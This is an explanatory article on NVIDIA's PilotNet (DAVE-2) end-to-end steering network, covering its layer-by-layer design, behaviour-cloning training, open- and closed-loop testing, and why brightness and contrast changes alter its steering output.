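# End-to-end steering networks such as NVIDIA's PilotNet and their sensitivity to brightness and lighting

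## What is an end-to-end steering network, and how is one tested?

An end-to-end steering network is a neural network that takes camera images and outputs a steering command, with no separately built stage for perception or planning. The best-known example is PilotNet, which the chip maker NVIDIA published in 2016 as DAVE-2 and later renamed; both names remain in use. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) reported that on a typical drive in New Jersey the test car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Ten years later, researchers still run tests on PilotNet, including tests of whether it still steers well when the image gets brighter or darker.

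### One camera frame, two kinds of system

A single frame from a camera behind the windscreen might show a narrow street without lane markings, a van parked on the right and low sun on the tarmac.

In a modular driving system, the classical design, that frame passes through a chain of separate programs. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu et al., 2019) divides the chain into four parts. Perception and localisation turn the pixels into a description of the scene, including the road surface, the van's size and distance, and the car's position on the map. High-level path planning supplies the route, which continues to the end of the street. Behaviour arbitration, a lower-level planner, lays out a path that swings left around the van and back again. A motion controller then converts the path into steering and corrects the car when it strays. The lower-level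 planner receives only the description, not the pixels, so the low sun can cause harm only by making perception miss or misplace something. If the car clips the van, an engineer can check whether the description included the van.

An end-to-end network computes a steering command from a camera frame without first producing a list of detected objects. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran a DAVE-2-type network on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. Their software takes an image of 800 by 503 pixels, cuts 204 rows off the top and 35 off the bottom so that mostly road remains, and feeds the rest through eight learned layers, which output a single number, the steering command. Bojarski's team noted in 2016 that one cannot cleanly separate the layers that extract features from those that act as the controller. This matters for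 lighting because pixel brightness enters the same calculation that produces the steering command.

The same Passat also carried a modular system, which used LiDAR, a laser scanner, instead of the camera. It grouped the returning points into boxes, then planned a path around them. Because the two systems differ in both sensor and design, comparing their robustness cannot show which design copes better with light.

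The NVIDIA team argued for end-to-end training because a modular system optimises criteria chosen for being easy for people to interpret, such as how well it detects lane markings, and a good score on these doesn't guarantee good driving. Training the whole system at once lets every part adjust to the final task, and the team expected this to produce smaller and better systems. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) later added in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that hand-designed interfaces between modules lose information. They also acknowledged the drawback that nobody can follow in detail how a large network arrives at its output.

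### Learning by copying, and what copying leaves out

Such networks are usually trained by behaviour cloning, in which they learn to reproduce the commands that a human driver gave for the same images, without any explanation of why the driver gave them.

In practice, somebody drives a car around while it records video and, at the same moments, the angle of the steering wheel. Each image and its steering command form a training pair. The training program shows the network an image, compares the network's output with the driver's command, and nudges the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to shrink the difference. It repeats this over the whole collection, looking for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the mean squared error:

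$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F_\theta(o_i) - a_i\right)^2$$

Here $o_i$ is an image, $a_i$ is the steering command that goes with it, and $F_\theta(o_i)$ is the network's output. The formula trains the network to match the driver on the $N$ recorded images. It has no term for lanes, kerbs or staying on the road, and it does not determine what the network does with an image unlike any of the recorded ones.

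Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it receives in use. A person who took every driving lesson on dry summer afternoons faces a similar shift when driving home on a wet November night, because the road looks different even though the rules are the same.

Some of the shift comes from the network's own mistakes. Human drivers keep to their lane, so the recordings contain few images of a car that is halfway out of it. A small steering error moves the car slightly off line, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, and the next error may be larger. Bojarski's team found that with human driving data alone, the car would slowly drift off the road. They added shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. An early version on a small wheeled robot, trained with shifted but not rotated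 images, followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. It stayed on the path when the team added rotated images.

Lighting is an external source of distribution shift, but a given light counts as a shift only if it differs from the light in the training recordings. NVIDIA collected its 2016 data by day and night, in sun, fog, snow and rain, sometimes with glare from a low sun. If a research group trains its own copy of the network on a few weeks of cloudy driving, that copy can fail in light that gave the original no trouble. A test result therefore applies to the network as trained on a particular set of data, not to the design in general. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017, NVIDIA's engineers tuned their car on recordings made on the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and it drove worse when the sun came out.

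### From ALVINN to PilotNet

End-to-end steering predates NVIDIA's work. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered from low-resolution camera images and a coarse range finder using a network with only 30 hidden units. He was already adding images of a car that had drifted off centre to the training set. In 2003 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, funded a six-month project called DAVE. Its vehicle was a 50-centimetre model car with two cameras, and its network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small learned filters across the whole image. DAVE could drive through a littered construction site for some tens of metres, but in complex surroundings it crashed about every 20 metres. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the car also seemed to steer systematically towards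 the sun whenever the sun was low in the picture. Two members of the DAVE project, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined NVIDIA in February 2015 to try the idea on real cars and public roads, which led to DAVE-2.

### Why researchers still test a network from 2016

Production driving systems are now far larger than the original 2016 network, which has about 250,000 weights. By 2020, NVIDIA's own research version output a path for the car to follow instead of a steering angle, and just one of its layers, with 10,240 inputs and 256 outputs, had about 2.6 million weights.

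Researchers probably still use DAVE-2 for practical reasons. It is small, its design is public, and a university group can retrain it from scratch on its own recordings, as the Passat team did with 292,000 image-command pairs from 150 drives. Habit is another reason. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) notes that many earlier testing studies used DAVE-2. New results are more useful when they can be compared with earlier ones.

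Networks that share the name DAVE-2 can differ in design, however, which makes their results harder to compare. The "DAVE-2" in that 2025 benchmark has three convolutional layers and five fully connected ones, and it controls the throttle as well as the steering. The Passat's version has five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it controls only the steering. Results from either are some evidence about small networks that learned to steer by copying, but much weaker evidence about a commercial system with many cameras and other sensors to fall back on.

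### Recorded images and closed loops

There are two basic ways to find out how a steering network copes with a change of light.

A recorded-image test, also called an offline or open-loop test, uses stored images. The tester darkens each image, for example by multiplying every pixel value by 0.5, runs the network on it and compares the output with a reference. The network's output has no effect on the next image. The test measures error if the reference is the human driver's command, and sensitivity if the reference is the network's own output on the unaltered image. A network can have low sensitivity and still steer badly, for example if it gives the same wrong command in every light.

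In a closed-loop test, the network steers a real or simulated car, so its steering affects the next image it receives. If it turns late into a bend, it has to steer the next stretch of road from the wrong position. Testers usually report the success rate (the share of drives finished without leaving the road, colliding or running out of time), the cross-track error (the sideways distance between the car and its reference path) and some measure of steering jitter.

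*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that testing on stored images is faster than closed-loop testing, which takes longer because the network has to drive. The slower test can reveal failures that an average error on recorded images misses. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues compared two of the 45 networks they had trained. The two had similar average errors on recorded images, but in simulated driving one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The crashing network had made a large mistake in a turn, too brief to stand out in an average over a whole recording.

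The timing and direction of steering errors matter as much as their size. At 20 km/h and 30 images a second, a car travels about 19 centimetres between images, so a wrong command on a single frame barely moves it. The same error held for two seconds acts over 11 metres of road. Errors that alternate between left and right may largely cancel, but a steady bias to one side eventually causes a crash. The average squared error on stored images does not distinguish between these cases.

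### What a simulator does

Most closed-loop tests take place in a driving simulator, which repeats four steps many times a second:

1. Render: it draws the image that the car's camera would record from the current position, including the light.
2. Infer: the network computes a steering command from that image.
3. Steer: the simulator applies the command to the virtual car.
4. Update: a model of the car's motion moves it forward by one time step, and the new position determines the next image.

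A tester can change the light at two points in this loop. A scene lighting change, such as a lower sun, acts during the first step, before the image exists. A pixel perturbation alters the finished image between the first and second steps. The testing tool PerturbationDrive (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) applies pixel perturbations by intercepting each frame, changing it and passing it on to the network. At 30 images a second, it has 33.3 milliseconds for each one. If a perturbation takes longer, the delay alone could make the car crash. The 2025 benchmark dropped one type of blur because it needed 95.6 milliseconds.

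Three simulators recur in this field:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving, with towns, traffic, pedestrians and adjustable weather and light. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes wide use in both universities and industry.
- The Udacity simulator, from the online-teaching company of that name, runs on the Unity game engine at 20 images a second and offers day and night, rain, snow and fog.
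- The Donkey Car simulator, also built on Unity, contains a digital copy of a radio-controlled car at 1:16 scale and runs at 30 images a second. It has no weather variations, so the 2025 benchmark used it for pixel perturbations only.

NVIDIA's 2016 simulator replayed video from a human-driven car instead of rendering a virtual world. It warped each frame to approximate the view from where the network's steering would have put the car, and reset the position after a drift of more than a metre. The lighting in such a test is real, but it is fixed when the video is recorded, so testers cannot vary the height of the sun.

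### The two claims

Two claims run through this research, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that modest changes in light can make these networks fail. Studies usually rate the strength of a perturbation from 1 to 5. In PerturbationDrive, three people set the top of that scale by strengthening each effect until they could no longer tell from the image how to drive, then reducing it slightly. A failure at level 5 is therefore a failure on an image that a human can only just interpret. Failures at levels 1 and 2 would support the claim far better because the changes are smaller. "Fail" can also mean either that the network outputs a wrong steering angle for a stored image or that the car leaves the road.

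The other claim is that failures in a simulator are evidence of how a network would drive on real roads. Researchers call the difference between simulated and physical driving the reality gap, and it can be large even under unaltered lighting. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450-metre street in Munich inside CARLA and let the same DAVE-2 network drive both versions. It finished all three runs on the real street. With CARLA's ordinary images it finished none, and each run ended before a quarter of the route. When the team replaced those images with ones reconstructed from recordings of the real street, the network again finished all three. Three runs on one street is a small sample, but the large difference suggests that a crash in a darkened simulator may be due to the darkness, the simulator's graphics, or both. The usual remedy is to train the network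 on the simulator's own images, so that it drives well there under nominal conditions (the unaltered baseline) before the light is dimmed. The tester can then attribute new crashes to the change of light, but the network being tested has learned to drive in the simulator rather than on a real road.

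## How is PilotNet built and trained?

The 2016 network is small enough to check by hand, which is useful because one puzzling number in NVIDIA's diagram probably led some programmers to build a network about six times as large under the same name.

### The network, layer by layer

In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues described a network with nine layers: one normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues, 2017) includes a diagram showing the size of each layer.

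The input is a colour image 66 pixels high and 200 pixels wide. NVIDIA's software splits it into Y, U and V planes. The Y plane holds the brightness of each pixel, and the U and V planes hold its colour.

The normalisation layer rescales the pixel values to a range that suits training. NVIDIA's engineers set its constants by hand, and training does not change them. The 2016 paper does not give these constants, so anyone who rebuilds the network has to choose their own. ArvindChandran's *car-behavioral-cloning*, an open-source copy for the Udacity simulator, divides each pixel value by 127.5 and subtracts 1, which turns the usual range of 0 to 255 into −1 to 1. Because a fixed formula like this treats every image the same way, a dark image stays darker than a bright one after normalisation.

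The convolutional layers come next. Each slides a set of small filters across its input. A filter in the first layer covers 5 by 5 pixels on all three planes, so it has 75 weights, plus one more adjustable number called a bias. At every stop, the layer multiplies the 75 values under the filter by the 75 weights and adds up the results. The filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which roughly halves the height and width. For a side of $n$ pixels, a filter of width $k$ and a stride of $s$, the output has this many values along that side:

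$$n_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

For the image height, this gives (66 − 5)/2 + 1 = 31.5, which rounds down to 31. The first layer has 24 filters, so it produces 24 maps of 31 by 98 values. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table. "Parameters" is the number of adjustable values, including biases. "Connections" is the number of multiplications by a weight, which is much larger because each filter reuses its weights at every position.

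| Layer | Filter and stride | Output (maps × height × width) | Parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | fixed formula | 3 × 66 × 200 | 0 | – |
| Convolution 1 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 24 × 31 × 98 | 1,824 | 5,468,400 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 36 × 14 × 47 | 21,636 | 14,212,800 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 × 5, stride 2 | 48 × 5 × 22 | 43,248 | 4,752,000 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 × 3 × 20 | 27,712 | 1,658,880 |
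| Convolution 5 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | 64 × 1 × 18 | 36,928 | 663,552 |
| Fully connected 1 | – | 100 | 115,300 | 115,200 |
| Fully connected 2 | – | 50 | 5,050 | 5,000 |
| Fully connected 3 | – | 10 | 510 | 500 |
| Output | – | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **252,219** | **26,876,342** |

NVIDIA reported about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections, and both figures match the calculated totals. The parameter total is 252,219 with the 397 biases and 251,822 without them, and both round to 250,000. The layer summary in ArvindChandran's project also gives 252,219.

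The 2017 diagram has a label, "1164 neurons", between the last convolution and the first fully connected layer. The label is probably a slip, because the last convolution produces 64 maps of 1 by 18 values, or 1,152 numbers. A programmer who reads it as another fully connected layer adds about 1.34 million parameters, for a total of 1.6 million. This seems to have happened in the open-source copy of the network that Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues (2017) used for the small radio-controlled car in *DeepPicar*. They found an extra layer of roughly 1.3 million parameters and removed it to match NVIDIA's design.

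Papers also report different numbers of fully connected layers, but only because they count them differently. NVIDIA counted three, leaving out the single output unit, while Bechtel's team included it and counted four. Both still reached a total of nine layers because Bechtel's team left out the normalisation layer, which NVIDIA counted.

The convolutions reduce the image to a single row of 18 positions, with 64 numbers at each. Each position depends on a 61-by-61-pixel square of the input, almost the full height of the image, and neighbouring squares start eight pixels apart. The row therefore preserves where things lie from left to right, which steering mostly depends on. The fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, reduce the 1,152 numbers to 100, then 50, then 10, then one steering command.

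Networks like this also apply a non-linear function after each layer, because without one the layers together would compute only a single weighted sum of the pixels. Bojarski's team did not specify this function, the learning rate or the number of passes through the training data in their 2016 paper, so two groups can follow it faithfully and still train different networks. ArvindChandran used the exponential linear unit, which leaves positive values unchanged and compresses negative ones.

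### Why the output is 1/r

The network's output is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car would drive if the driver held the steering wheel still. The value is negative for left turns and positive for right turns. NVIDIA's equipment read the steering angle from the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units. The team expressed the angle as 1/r so that the target would not depend on the car's geometry, since the same steering angle turns a short car more sharply than a long one.

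The turning radius r would make a poor training target because it becomes infinite on a straight road. A very slight left turn might have r = −1,000 and a very slight right turn r = +1,000, so the targets would be 2,000 apart even though the steering wheel is in almost the same position. With 1/r as the target, the values are −0.001 and +0.001, and a straight road is 0.

The choice also determines which errors count as large when training minimises the squared error. If the network steers along a circle with a radius of 1,000 metres on a straight road, its error is 0.001. If it steers along a circle with a radius of 52.6 metres in a bend that requires a radius of 50 metres, its error is also 0.001, so the two mistakes add the same amount to the total.

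### Seventy-two hours of driving

By 28 March 2016 NVIDIA had about 72 hours of recordings from two cars, a Lincoln MKZ and a Ford Focus. Most of the driving was in central New Jersey, with some motorway driving in Illinois, Michigan, Pennsylvania and New York. Besides motorways, the routes included two-lane roads with and without markings, residential streets with parked cars, tunnels and unpaved roads.

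The range of light and weather, from night driving to glare from a low sun, was wide for a first data set, but NVIDIA published no breakdown of it, so night driving could have made up three of the 72 hours or thirty. This makes it hard to judge how well the original network should cope with darkness, because behaviour cloning does little to improve accuracy in conditions that contribute few images to the average error.

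The team then selected frames from the recordings, which staff had labelled by road type, weather and what the driver was doing. The team kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane and sampled them at 10 images a second, because a higher rate adds near-duplicates. At that rate, 72 hours would yield at most 2.6 million images per camera before the team discarded lane changes and turns.

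Bojarski and colleagues also raised the share of training frames from curves. Most driving is nearly straight, so a network that always output a value near zero would have a low average error on a random sample of driving. *Nvidia Autopilot Model* (2017), a programmer's blog post, describes a home-made copy that turned slightly left and right but rarely strayed far from driving straight. The programmer trained it on compressed images from a different data set, so a lack of curves is only one possible cause. Bojarski and colleagues mentioned no similar rebalancing for light or weather.

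Copies of the network often need another correction, for training data with more turns in one direction than the other. *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* describes a version trained on a simulated circuit with more left bends than right. The researchers mirrored every image and reversed the sign of its steering angle, which doubled the dataset from 34,288 images to 68,576 and removed the bias to the left.

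### How shifted and rotated views teach recovery

NVIDIA mounted three cameras behind the windscreen to record the off-centre views that human driving lacks. While the car drives in the middle of its lane, the left camera records roughly what the centre camera would see if the car were too far left, and the right camera does the same for a car too far right. The network uses only the centre camera when it steers.

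In a 2020 account, Bojarski and colleagues described an early experiment in which they strapped three GoPro cameras to a car with suction cups and trained a network to identify which camera had taken an image. The network learned to do so, which gave the team confidence to try more complex tasks.

The two side cameras provide only two fixed offsets. NVIDIA simulated the offsets in between, and a car pointing the wrong way, by warping the image from the nearest camera. A correct warp would require the distance to every object, which NVIDIA didn't have, so it assumed that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground and everything above is infinitely far away. This keeps road markings about right but distorts poles, trees and other cars.

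The software randomly drew the size of each artificial shift and rotation from a bell curve centred on zero, with twice the standard deviation that NVIDIA had measured in human drivers. In 2020 the team reported a standard deviation of 20 centimetres for its human drivers. If that also held in 2016, about two thirds of the artificial shifts were smaller than 40 centimetres and about one in eighty exceeded a metre.

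NVIDIA did not print its formula for the steering labels that bring the car back within two seconds, but a simple version shows the idea. Suppose a car travels at $v$ = 10 metres a second (36 km/h) along a straight road, so the human driver's label is 0. The software shifts the view by $y$ = 0.5 metres to the right. To return to the middle and end up pointing straight ahead, the car can steer left for one second and then equally hard to the right for one second. An arc of curvature 1/r moves the car sideways by about $v^2/2r$ in its first second, and the opposite arc adds the same amount, so:

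$$\frac{v^2}{r} = y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{r} = \frac{y}{v^2} = \frac{0.5}{100} = 0.005$$

The image shows the start of this manoeuvre, so its new label is −0.005, a gentle left turn with a radius of 200 metres. If the original label had been +0.010, for a right-hand bend, the new label would be about +0.005.

At 20 metres a second, the same half-metre shift needs a correction of only 0.00125, a quarter as much. Because a single image does not show the car's speed, training on squared error pushes the output towards the average label for similar images, which may be too sharp for a fast car and too weak for a slow one.

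Many later copies skip this calculation and use a constant. ArvindChandran adds 0.2 to the steering value for images from the left camera and subtracts 0.2 for those from the right. *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* uses 0.22, chosen after testing several values. A constant works on a simulated circuit, but two copies with identical layers can learn to steer back to the centre more or less sharply, depending on the constant. This affects whether a car recovers after a patch of bad light has made it steer off line.

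### Measuring autonomy

NVIDIA tested each network first in its video-based simulator and then on the road. In the simulator, every reset after a drift of more than a metre counted as a human intervention. The team assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds, enough to grab the wheel, re-centre the car and switch the system back on, and calculated:

$$\text{autonomy} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{number of interventions} \times 6\ \text{s}}{\text{elapsed time in s}}\right) \times 100\%$$

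Ten interventions in ten minutes, at six seconds each, take up 60 of 600 seconds, which gives an autonomy score of 90%. The simulator's test routes amounted to about three hours of driving, so a network could have at most about 36 interventions and still score 98%.

The 98% road result uses a slightly different measure, the share of time the car steered itself. Bojarski and colleagues reported it as typical for the drive from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided motorway, without an intervention. If each takeover on the way to Atlantic Highlands lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one takeover every five minutes. That is impressive for a network with a quarter of a million weights, but a driver still had to watch the road the whole way.

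Measuring autonomy as a percentage of time also makes large differences in reliability look small. The NVIDIA team later switched to the mean distance between failures, the average distance the car covers before a human has to take over. In the 2020 account, early PilotNet averaged about 10 kilometres on the Parkway, while the best version of 2020 averaged about 500 kilometres on motorways. At a steady 100 km/h, with six seconds for each takeover, those distances correspond to autonomy scores of 98.3% and 99.97%, so a fiftyfold improvement raises the score by less than two percentage points.

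Averaging is the larger problem for measuring the effect of light. If a car drives for fifty minutes under cloud with no interventions, then for ten minutes into a low sun with ten interventions, it scores 98.3% for the hour but only 90% for the ten minutes of sun. NVIDIA's published figure is not broken down by lighting. The formula also counts a slow drift over the one-metre limit the same as a swerve towards a tree, and a car that wanders to 90 centimetres and back does not lower its score.

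### Which parts of the image affect the steering

The 2016 paper presented feature maps from the network's first two convolutional layers. For a photograph of an unpaved road, the maps showed the outline of the road, although the network was trained without labelled road edges. For a photograph of a forest, they showed mostly noise.

Bojarski and colleagues (2017) computed a mask over the input image that highlights the regions with the most influence on the steering. They averaged all the maps in the last convolutional layer into one, enlarged the result to the size of the maps in the layer before, and multiplied it by the average of those maps. They repeated these steps layer by layer back to the input. A region stands out in the final mask only if every layer responded to it.

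In the published examples, the mask highlights solid and dashed lane lines and the bottom edges of cars. Where there are no lane lines, it highlights parked cars or the border between grass and tarmac. It does not highlight a crosswalk line that runs nearly across the direction of travel. In one image it highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle, although to the team's knowledge the training data had never included that type of vehicle.

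Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions control the network's output. They shifted these regions, plus a 30-pixel margin, sideways in each image while leaving everything else in place, and ran the network again. They then repeated the test, shifting only the background. Across 200 images, the median change in the steering output, 1/r, was almost as large when they moved the highlighted regions as when they moved the whole image. It was far smaller when they moved only the background.

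The experiment is good evidence that the network steers by things on and beside the road, but weaker evidence about which things, because a 30-pixel margin in an image 66 pixels high must have included much of the surroundings. The team also moved objects without making them lighter or darker, so the experiment did not test the effect of lighting. A network that steers by the edge between grass and tarmac can still fail to detect that edge when a shadow falls across it, or mistake the shadow's edge for it.

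### What NVIDIA changed by 2020

The 2020 version of PilotNet outputs a path and lane boundaries instead of a steering command, and a separate controller turns the wheel to keep the car on the path. This version therefore no longer fits the strict definition of an end-to-end steering network.

The team gave several reasons for switching from a steering angle to a path. The same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A single angle also does not show where the car will be in a few seconds, and it is hard to combine with the output of an obstacle detector. The new version was trained to predict a path of 100 three-dimensional points spaced a metre apart. It computes seven such paths at once, and an external navigation system picks one. The paths cover keeping the lane, the two halves of a lane change in either direction,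 and taking the left or right branch where the road splits.

The training target also changed. At first it was the path the human driver had taken, but the team found that networks trained this way could learn to steer by the distortions in the warped images, which worked well in the simulator and badly on the road. People now mark the lane edges in the recordings, and the network learns to follow the line midway between them. This is no longer plain behaviour cloning, because the driver might never have followed that line exactly.

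The 2020 network also takes a more detailed image, 209 pixels wide and 113 high, with extra resolution for the distant road. The software crops each image at the horizon to remove the sky. The network's first layer is batch normalisation, which scales the input using averages gathered during training instead of constants set by hand. The next layers are grouped into residual blocks. Each block has a shortcut that adds its input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. Training uses millions of frames and takes about two weeks.

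This system needed one intervention on the motorway during a trip of about 1,300 kilometres from New Jersey to North Carolina and back, partly at night and in heavy rain. Bojarski and colleagues noted that it used a single front camera, without a laser scanner, radar or map. The result is weak evidence about the 2016 network, which has different layers, data and output.

### The versions in later studies

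Researchers have changed the network's inputs, outputs and size. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) cites a version that takes navigation commands and predicts acceleration as well as steering. *Vision-based Navigation of Autonomous Vehicle in Roadway Environments with Unexpected Hazards* (2018) describes a network "similar to DAVE-2" with an input of 400 by 600 pixels and 7,970,619 parameters, about 32 times as many as the original.

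Some of the changes matter for brightness tests. Bechtel's toy car can steer only 30 degrees left, straight ahead or 30 degrees right, so its software rounds the network's output to the nearest of these. If darkness shifts the output from 2 degrees to 12, the car still drives straight, but at 16 it turns the full 30 degrees. Bechtel's team said that lighting significantly affected the network's accuracy but did not measure by how much.

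A classification network, which chooses among a fixed set of steering classes, has a similar threshold. It usually has a softmax layer, which converts the outputs into shares that add up to 1. *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* (2017) uses three classes. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) divided the steering range into steps of a tenth for their tests in the CARLA simulator. They also shrank the image to 64 by 48 greyscale pixels and trained only on "clear noon" weather, so any other simulated light was new to their network.

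Dropout, which switches off a random part of a layer during training, makes a network rely less on any single feature. If a network also controls the throttle, a change of light can alter the car's speed as well as its direction. Donkey Car's *Keras Parts*, the documentation for a toy-car platform, includes a model that outputs both steering and throttle and also takes the car's measured acceleration as input.

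The number of passes through the training data can determine whether PilotNet keeps a car on the road. *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* trained a copy of PilotNet for 30 passes, and the car left the simulated road in a curve. Dropout helped only partly. With the layers, recordings and lighting unchanged, the car completed the circuit when training stopped earlier, before the error on held-back images began to rise.

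| Version | Changes to input, layers or training | Output |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2016 | original design | 1/r |
| Bechtel and colleagues | RGB instead of YUV input | steering angle, rounded to one of three |
| *Learning a CNN-based End-to-End Controller for a Formula Racecar* | pooling layers, which shrink the maps between convolutions | one of three steering classes |
| ArvindChandran | dropout; random changes of brightness and added shadows in training | steering angle |
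| Michelmore and colleagues | small greyscale input; dropout in one of three variants; "clear noon" only | one of several steering classes |
| *An End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Autonomous Driving* | input of 320 × 65 pixels; early end to training | steering angle |
| Donkey Car | acceleration measurements as extra input | steering and throttle |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025 benchmark | three convolutional and five fully connected layers | steering and throttle |
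| NVIDIA, 2020 | batch normalisation; residual blocks; lane centre as target | lane boundaries and trajectories |

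## Why can a brighter or darker image change the steering?

Halving every pixel value in a photograph of a road darkens it, but people can still see where the road goes. A steering network calculates its output from the pixel values, so the same edit changes almost every number in its calculation. The effect on the steering depends on the kind of edit and on what the network learned from its training images.

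### Formulas for brightness changes

Let $x$ be the value of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and $x'$ its value after the change. Most brightness tests use one or more of these operations:

- A gain multiplies every value by a constant: $x' = cx$.
- An additive shift adds a constant: $x' = x + b$.
- A gamma change bends the scale between black and white and leaves both ends in place: $x' = 255\,(x/255)^{\gamma}$. In this formula a $\gamma$ above 1 darkens the image. Some programs use $1/\gamma$ as the exponent, which reverses the effect.
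- A contrast change pushes values away from a midpoint $m$ or pulls them towards it: $x' = m + k(x - m)$. The midpoint can be mid-grey (127.5) or the image's own average.
- Clipping replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 255 with 255: $x' = \min(\max(x, 0), 255)$. It follows the other operations because an ordinary 8-bit image cannot store values outside that range.

Take lane paint with a value of 200 next to asphalt with a value of 80:

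| Change | Lane paint | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Gain of 1.6, then clipping | 255 | 128 | 127 |
| Shift of −60 | 140 | 20 | 120 |
| Gamma of 2 | 157 | 25 | 132 |
| Contrast of 0.5 around mid-grey | 164 | 104 | 60 |

Three of these changes darken both surfaces, but the gain halves the difference between them, the shift preserves it and the gamma change slightly increases it. Two studies' "darkening" tests can therefore place quite different demands on a network. *Lost in Fog* (2026), which tests driving models that also process language, uses gains of 0.4 and 1.6 to imitate the sudden exposure changes of a tunnel entrance or direct sun.

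Lambertenghi and colleagues tested brightness and contrast separately in their 2025 benchmark. Their DAVE-2 network finished 96% of its drives in the Donkey Car simulator under the brightness changes but only 52% under the contrast changes. In the Udacity simulator, the figures were 92% and 90%. The team set the strength of each effect by eye, so a given level of brightness change is not equivalent to the same level of contrast change.

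### What reaches the first layer

The derivation below is plain algebra and does not come from a published study of steering networks, but work on other image networks confirms its main steps.

Many copies of PilotNet normalise each pixel value with $z = x/127.5 - 1$. If a gain $c$ changes $x$ to $cx$, and nothing clips, the normalised value becomes

$$z' = \frac{cx}{127.5} - 1 = c(z + 1) - 1 = cz + (c - 1).$$

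The first layer therefore receives a rescaled image with a constant added. At half brightness, $z' = 0.5z - 0.5$. The constant appears because a gain multiplies each value's distance from black, while the normalisation puts zero at mid-grey. The image is rescaled without a constant if the network only divides by 255, or if it uses the $z$ formula and the tester changes the contrast around 127.5 instead of the brightness.

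For a convolutional filter with weights $w_i$ and bias $\beta$, the result after a gain is

$$a' = c\sum_i w_i z_i + (c - 1)\sum_i w_i + \beta.$$

If the weights sum to zero, the middle term vanishes. Such a filter computes differences between neighbouring pixels, so a constant added to all of them cancels out. Rescaling the pixels still changes the result, because halving two numbers also halves their difference. The bias stays the same, so it has a larger relative effect in a dark image than in a bright one.

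In *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, Perez and Yu (2025) derived the same result for a general change from $x$ to $gx + o$. They also examined several networks trained to classify photographs and found that most filters worked mainly by taking differences. However, nothing in training forces a filter's weights to sum to zero, and a small imbalance can matter. With weights of +1 on the paint and −0.5 on the asphalt, the weighted sum falls from 0.75 to 0.13 at half brightness, a loss of 83% instead of 50%.

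Perez and Yu checked whether this imbalance was linked to mistakes. They applied random gains and shifts to test photographs, then picked the 100 images that produced the strongest response in each first-layer filter. The network misclassified about 67% of the images for the most unbalanced filters and about 30% for the most balanced ones. This is a correlation in a network that classifies objects, so it is only indirect evidence about steering.

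Some DAVE-2 versions use batch normalisation, but this does not remove the sensitivity to brightness, because it applies the same stored averages to dark and bright images. Subtracting each image's own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation would cancel a uniform gain or shift, as Saied and Fleuret (2026) note in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*.

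### A lane line that disappears

Bojarski and colleagues found that PilotNet steers largely by lane lines, road borders and parked cars. A network can locate these only through differences between neighbouring pixels. A filter with two weights, +1 and −1, shows what can go wrong.

Place the +1 on lane paint (200) and the −1 on asphalt (80). After normalisation these values are 0.57 and −0.37, so the edge response is 0.94. Give the filter a bias of −0.6, which makes it unresponsive to faint edges such as cracks and stains, and follow it with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common non-linear function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. The activation, the number passed on to the next layer, is

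$$\max(0,\ 0.94 - 0.6) = 0.34.$$

At half brightness the paint is 100 and the asphalt 40. The edge response falls to 0.47, and the activation is

$$\max(0,\ 0.47 - 0.6) = 0.$$

In this example, the activation is zero at any gain below about 0.64, so halving the brightness removes the signal entirely rather than halving it. Brightening the image raises the activation until the paint reaches the maximum pixel value of 255, at a gain of 1.275. Beyond that, the asphalt keeps getting brighter while the paint can't, so the activation falls, and it is zero again above a gain of about 2.2.

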